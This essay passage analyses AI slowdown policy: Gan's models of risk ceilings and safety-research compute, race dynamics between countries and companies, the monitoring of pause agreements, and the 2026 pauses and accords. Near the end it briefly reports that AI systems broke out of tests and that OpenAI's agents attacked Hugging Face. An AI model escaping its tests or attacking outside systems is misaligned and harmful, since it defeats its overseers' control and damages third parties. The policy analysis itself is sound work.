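A regulator might want to promise that AI will stay below a certain level of danger and that safety measures won't delay it by more than a certain amount of time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when the regulator can keep both promises, given that nobody knows how productive safety research is.

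Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements about the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. At full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. If the leader stopped, a rival country would need about a year to catch up, so Gan allows a 12-month delay. He caps the danger at about 4.9% a month for three leading companies combined.

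Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If safety research were as productive as Gan assumes and used all the companies' computing power, this would take about 17 months, well within the 30 months available. If the research were less than 57% as productive, it would take more than 30 months, and no policy could fulfil both promises.

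Gan then describes a policy that can keep them, provided safety research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. For the first year, a company uses all its computing power for safety research. Its total computing power quadruples in that year, so development that would have needed half of it at the start now needs only an eighth. The company then develops AI at the original pace, a year late, and uses the rest of its computing power for more safety research. If safety research is 69% as productive as assumed, the chance of losing control falls from 75% to 8%. Customers get no AI services until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If research is between 57% and 69% as productive as assumed, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

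Gan's result on timing is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's advice. In Gan's basic scenario, a 12-month pause works best right at the start, cutting the chance of catastrophe to 15%. The two models differ on what happens during a late pause. In Bostrom's, the danger comes mainly from launching the system, and research becomes far more productive once the system exists. In Gan's, a powerful system remains dangerous while researchers study it, and knowledge gained early protects people from every later system. Gan also tried a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive during development and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. There, the best time to pause was after about nine months, which left a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly better than the 30% from pausing immediately.

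Slowing down can make catastrophe more likely. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that limits computing power for development raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with each dangerous model.

Gan says his inputs are judgements rather than estimates. He notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%. His productivity limits don't change if the danger and the cap fall in the same proportion. If the danger were a tenth as great but the cap stayed the same, researchers would need about seven months of full-time safety work instead of 17. The most important input is the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

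### What happens when readiness counts

Most of these models treat waiting as a way to make AI safer. They include little or nothing about whether the society that receives the AI would use it well.

| Model | What waiting improves | What waiting costs | Social readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Safety of the transition | Risk to civilisation from other causes | Left out |
| Bostrom | Safety of the launch | Deaths of living people and later benefits | Left out, since life after success is equally good whatever the date |
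| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Knowledge of harms | Delayed benefits | Included in an extension, but only as improvement |
| Gan | Safety knowledge | Lost services, a rival's progress and danger from current models | Left out |

Jones's planner, as Bostrom describes the model, also weighs growth and survival without asking who governs the result.

The extension by Koh and Sanguanmoo comes closest. In their model, a harmful technology can become beneficial over time, for example because governments pass laws and build institutions, and they assume this is harder once people are using the technology on a large scale. Waiting then has value even if nobody learns anything. But the technology can only change from harmful to beneficial, so the model can't represent a society whose courts or elections are getting weaker.

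Readiness could easily matter more than the background danger. Between 2027 and 2035, Taylor's estimates of F rise by about 3% a year and MacAskill's by about 5%. From 2035 to 2045, hers fall by about 7% a year and his by about 5%. These changes are dozens of times larger than a hazard of 0.1% a year. With these estimates, the stopping rule would favour waiting until 2035 even if AI safety made no progress. After that, if P were falling at 10% a year, further waiting would be worthwhile only while P was above about 40% on her figures, or 32% on his. However, these estimates are rough and don't directly apply to a deliberate delay.

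Readiness could also change the advice to skip ten years and pause at the end. With Bostrom's figures and a starting risk of 20%, building the system at once and pausing for 1.3 years would leave a risk of about 10.5%. Waiting ten years and then doing the same would leave about 6.3%. Someone who takes the impersonal view and puts h at 0.1% should prefer the later date, because its expected value is about 4% higher if F stays the same. If society became 10% better at using AI during those years, the advantage would grow to 14%. If it became 10% worse, the earlier date would be better.

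Even on the person-affecting view, the benefits depend on who controls the technology. Bostrom assumes that everyone gets the treatment extending life to 1,400 years. If only one person in ten got it and the others lived as long as before, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would drop from 97% to 77%. The formula also assumes that life after a successful launch has positive value, so it doesn't cover a dictatorship so cruel that its subjects would be better off dead and a longer life would make things worse.

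Gan's safest policy might look less attractive too. It would leave customers without AI services for two and a half years, when officials, courts and companies could be learning to live with AI by using it. If safety research proves as productive as Gan assumes, a policy with only seven and a half months of full-time safety work could keep both promises. After that, customers would get about 39% of the computing power. This shorter wait would leave an 8% chance of losing control, against 2% for the safest policy at the same productivity. The safest policy is clearly better on safety alone, but it would lose its advantage if the shorter wait made the future more than about 7% more valuable.

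Since nobody can forecast F with much confidence, a society could treat readiness as Bostrom treats safety, and proceed once certain tests go well rather than on a fixed date. For example, it might require that outside auditors can publish bad news, or that officials can use the system only with oversight from people free to refuse. Political tests would be harder to run than technical ones, because the people judging the results might be the ones the tests are supposed to restrain.

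## Can a society choose how fast AI arrives?

All these stopping rules assume that somebody can act on them. Bostrom admits that his models treat the date of superintelligence as if someone could simply set it, when several companies and governments affect the pace and each has to guess what the others would do if it slowed down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside OpenAI in September about how fast the race could safely go. OpenAI had released a much more powerful model days earlier.

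### Why rivals race when both would rather wait

Two countries can both prefer a joint pause to a race and still end up racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with hypothetical payoffs. The leading country's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

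Survival is worth 1 unit to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4. They share control equally unless one of them advances alone and takes all of it. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance.

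If the follower pauses, the leader gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the follower advances, the leader gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. The leader does better by advancing in both cases, and so does the follower. So both advance and get 1.0 each, although they would each get 2.5 if both paused.

This result depends on what governments believe. With Gan's other figures unchanged, neither country would gain by breaking a joint pause if control were worth less than 2 units, or if advancing alone carried more than a 34% risk of catastrophe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that some people expect the first country with advanced AI to dominate the world. They urge the United States to work on safety alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that everyone could lose.

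Fear of catastrophe might not be enough to stop a race, though. If advancing alone carried a 35% risk of catastrophe, each country would keep to a pause if it trusted the other to do the same. But it would race if it expected the other to race, because pausing alone would leave it worse off.

Companies can get into the same position. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more companies there are, the larger the share each puts into speed, so advanced AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. With enough competitors, companies keep racing even when the expected value of succeeding is negative.

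For example, suppose that winning is worth 100 to a company if there is no catastrophe, that every company loses 300 if there is one, and that the risk is 30% whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. But a company that stays out faces the same risk and expects −90. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects 0.2 × 70 − 90 = −76, so it joins.

In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where he is dean, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may be why some companies ask for regulation, since rules that bind everyone would reduce the pressure to neglect safety. In the model, one company's convincing promise to go slower could also lead others to slow down. Limiting computing power could backfire where there are few companies, because they would have spent some of it on safety. Dziuda, a co-author, suggests limiting the number of competitors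 and supporting those that remain. That could make the race safer, but it would also concentrate power.

### When companies might hold back by themselves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a somewhat more hopeful conclusion, because the companies in its model can watch each other and respond. Two companies each choose a speed between zero and full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. If either company goes beyond the threshold, both face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good. At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profits by α a year, and its rival's lowers them by β.

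When both companies race instead of staying at the threshold, their profits grow faster by

(1 − g)(α − β)

In the simplest version, the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far they go beyond the threshold. If that risk is smaller than the extra growth, they can't sustain the safe pace. A leader whose rival will race regardless compares the risk with (1 − g)α instead, because slowing down would give up growth without slowing the rival.

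Suppose α is 20%, β is 10% and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed.

| Yearly risk beyond the threshold | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race |
| Between 5% and 10% | Race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Can keep to the safe pace, and no longer gain by racing whatever happens |

Between 5% and 10%, both companies would prefer the safe pace, but a company that slows down alone may lose its lead and gain nothing. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, this range would fall to between 1% and 2%. Funding safety research could therefore make cooperation easier as well as making AI safer.

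Fudenberg and Koh's companies care only about their own profits. In this example, they would race despite a 4% yearly risk of disaster, about forty times Ord's estimate of the risk from all causes other than AI. Even at higher risks, the leader may keep racing if it is far beyond the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost it too much.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Companies often have more capable models than the ones they have released, so a company that broke an agreement could gain a lead before its rival noticed. In the same example, with future profits discounted at 12% a year and a 6% risk, the safe pace would hold only if each company's new models became visible within about three years. With a 5.1% risk, they would have to become visible within about three months.

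### What people have proposed

The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would also cover the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI and research on better algorithms. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws on work from their institute and describes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. Scher accepts that inspectors would have trouble telling dangerous AI work from harmless work.

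Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for superintelligence in 2040, depends mainly on the governments of the United States and China. In Gan's summary, they agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

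In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out options that the American government could use by itself. It suggests starting with a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lists the later, more demanding options: minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, limits on the models that companies use for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk.

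In September, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" asked companies to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators in companies, then coordinating the pace across the industry, and finally between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

MacAskill has proposed a global convention on the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI might improve extremely fast. Governments would negotiate how to handle the whole period, including questions that a pause alone would leave open, such as who owns resources in space.

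| Proposal | Who must agree | What someone must check | What ends the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban | States around the world | Computing infrastructure, training and research | No set date |
| Plan A | The United States and China | Declared chips, data centres and training runs | A planned restart in 2040 |
| AI Futures Project's August options | The American government | How companies use computing power, or how much risk they create | The pause is temporary, and the government can change the other rules |
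| Amodei's pacing | Companies first, then governments | What companies do, through evaluators inside them | Safety research and institutions catching up |
| MacAskill's convention | Governments | Whether very rapid progress has begun | Whatever the governments agree |

The proposals that need the fewest parties to agree can start soonest, but they do the least about rivals abroad. Even a purely American rule could be slow to take effect. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog points out that federal agencies routinely take 12 to 24 months to write a regulation, which companies can then challenge in court. In Gan's scenario, the final stage of AI progress lasts only 18 months at full speed, so the government would need to have the rule ready before that stage begins.

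### What happened in 2026

In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is what we would expect from Gan's table, in which pausing alone brings the lowest payoff.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that employees then asked the government to help build the tools to slow AI down if it ever became necessary. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", did not call for a slowdown at that point. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the message, according to Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*.

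Both companies also paused some of their work after AI systems had broken out of tests. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that in late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. Each company stopped its own work, so the pauses don't show whether rivals could stop together.

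*The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) describes the responses to Amodei's essay. Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. The White House pushed back, and Beijing called the essay fearmongering. Goertzel, an AI researcher, finds much of the worry reasonable but thinks it is mixed with self-interest and elitism.

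After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on superintelligence. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable. According to news reports, neither the accord nor the talks limited how fast anyone could develop AI. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. The incident channel could still be a first step towards limits, as the direct line between Washington and Moscow was.

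### Why a pause can become harder to keep

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, because at first 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap narrows. A joint pause therefore gives the leader that long to notice if the follower secretly starts again.

That time shrinks even if both countries keep the agreement. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. After one year of the pause, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months. After two years, it could catch up in 5.7 months, although the two countries' AI systems haven't changed.

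Inspections don't have to be perfect to deter cheating. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If its rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme, both countries are back in a race worth 1.0 each. With a 32% chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5

which is no better than keeping the agreement. But as the time for discovery shrinks, inspectors have to work faster. After two years, they need about twice as much monitoring as at the start, and in Gan's example it costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. The limit comes at about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, it could never begin.

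Monitoring just strict enough to deter a country leaves it indifferent between cheating and complying, and if it did cheat, it would succeed 68% of the time. A government that cared about being overtaken, as well as about its rival's incentive to cheat, would want much stricter inspections.

More equal rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's original monitoring cost, no agreement between them could begin. Taylor and MacAskill expect China to have drawn level with the United States by 2045. If they are right, a pause could be harder to agree on then than it is now.

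Two countries can make an agreement last longer. If both also commit to the same amount of safety research, Gan's limit rises from 19 months to about 25, compared with the five years that Plan A's pause is meant to last. The limit rises because cooperation becomes safer and cheating less attractive. The countries could also stop adding chips, which in Gan's model would keep the time for discovery from shrinking. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose is much harsher than Plan A, but its limits on computing infrastructure would help prevent that shrinkage.

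These dates depend on invented payoffs. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats doesn't reach the final level of AI first, because the leader eventually restarts and overtakes it. The shrinking time matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war.

Extreme danger can weaken deterrence too. In Gan's most pessimistic scenario, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join such a race, so its threat to restart wouldn't be believable. Six months of safety research would make the threat believable, but by month ten monitoring would have become too expensive.

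Choussat and Khoja think sceptics exaggerate the difficulty of checking an agreement. They argue that the United States and China could do it without futuristic technology, by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This would make it hard for a well-known company to cheat, but it would do less to uncover a project that a government had hidden from its own companies.

### Two earlier attempts at restraint

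In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results would be dangerous. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The American government issued detailed rules in 1976.

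The pause on recombinant DNA research was short, it covered specific experiments, and researchers knew what they had to work out before it ended. But few laboratories could do the experiments, and no large companies yet depended on them. Genentech, one of the first firms to use recombinant DNA commercially, started in 1976. AI companies have invested far more and have competitors close behind them.

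States went further with biological weapons, agreeing in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 never to develop or stockpile them. The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded a secret programme after signing it. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

The Biological Weapons Convention helped establish that such weapons are unacceptable, and most countries seem to have kept to it. But a single successful violation of an AI agreement might be enough to produce superintelligence. A secret AI project might be easier to find than a secret biological weapons programme, because large data centres use enormous amounts of electricity and need chips that few companies can make. That advantage would fade if researchers learned to build dangerous systems with much less computing power.

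### How restraint can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For instance, a country could lose its lead to a less careful rival, and well-meant rules can make this worse. In another of Gan's calculations, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the risk posed by the leading country's own AI from 75% to 65%, but if the follower keeps racing, it raises the risk for the whole world from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most at the end, when AI is most capable, which lets the reckless follower catch up.

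This is an argument against that rule more than against slowing down. If the leader instead spent 5% of its computing power on making AI more capable and 25% on safety throughout the period, the worldwide risk would fall from 80% to 41%. Or it could take computing power for safety from its customers and keep research at the same pace, so that it lost no ground to its rival. Gan estimates that this could cut the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 51%, while customers would lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the period.

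Restraint could also move dangerous work out of sight. Researchers might go to less cooperative countries, and a moratorium with an exemption for national security could shift the work from companies to the armed forces. Bostrom worries that a shift to the military would mean less oversight, more destructive uses and a greater danger of coups. An international agreement could also cover military projects, but enforcing it everywhere would concentrate power. A race can also concentrate power, since governments that fear losing have reasons to put AI under military control.

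Hardware can also build up during a pause. If computing power doubled every six months for five years, companies would have about a thousand times as much. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research would go about 32 times as fast, and two years of work would take about three weeks. A society that wanted to use AI carefully after a pause would need to limit chips during the pause or plan a slow restart.

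A society might pause AI development too early, decide the pause was pointless, and be less willing to pause again when it mattered. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, prefers to prepare now and act only if AI research becomes automated in ways that create serious risks. Under its plan, companies that crossed a set threshold would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to useful applications or safer methods. Even then, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh the harm from bad regulation. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests rules that governments can adjust as evidence comes in, so that AI moves slowly through the stages where extra time helps most. A threshold works only if somebody notices in time that it has been crossed,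 and OpenAI needed more than a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Fudenberg and Koh also note that critics warn government intervention in the pace of AI might mainly protect established firms. A pause on new models would help whichever company was ahead when the pause began.

Finally, a pause might never end, because each generation could leave the decision to a wiser one. Bostrom compares this to someone who decides to go for a swim, finds the water cold and thinks "not today", then thinks the same every day. The people who decide when to launch superintelligence will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting a few more decades may suit them. After those decades, other people in the same position will be in charge.

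How much the risk of a permanent halt should worry us depends on how much we expect to gain by waiting. In the first invented example, a twenty-year delay with little danger during the wait raised the expected value of the future from 0.32 to 0.44. If a permanent halt would make the future almost worthless, that delay would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of a permanent halt was below about 27%. An agreement could also be set to expire unless both sides renewed it, but a society that wasn't ready by the expiry date would have to negotiate again under pressure.

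Of the kinds of pause he considers, Bostrom finds one relatively attractive, in which a leading company pauses while it is ahead. This needs no new authority, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months long, which might be enough for final testing but would be far too short for courts, treaties or public values to change.

### Is the ability to slow down a sign of readiness?

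To slow down together, rivals have to accept the losses that delay brings, let others check on them and change course if the plan goes wrong. A civilisation needs these same abilities, among others, to use advanced AI well. One that reached 2045 without superintelligence because of a working treaty would already have shown that it had some of them. If it got there only because AI had proved hard to build, the delay would not be evidence of how well it could cooperate.

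Practice may also help. Inspectors who had checked data centres for ten years would know more about hiding places than first-time inspectors, and governments that had settled small disputes over an agreement might handle a large dispute better.

But a dictatorship could also stop AI development within its borders, probably more easily than a democracy. It might use the same control over chips and researchers to make sure nobody else ever had powerful AI. To judge whether a slowdown was a sign of readiness, we would need to know who had agreed to it, whether critics could still publish evidence against it, and whether anyone could end it without the consent of the people who gained power from it.

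A society can also be well prepared in other ways but unable to slow down. Its hospitals might adopt AI quickly and its courts might stay independent, while a foreign rival makes any delay dangerous. Better laws at home wouldn't remove that danger. The society would have to prepare while AI was advancing, and knowing the best date to proceed would help it much less.
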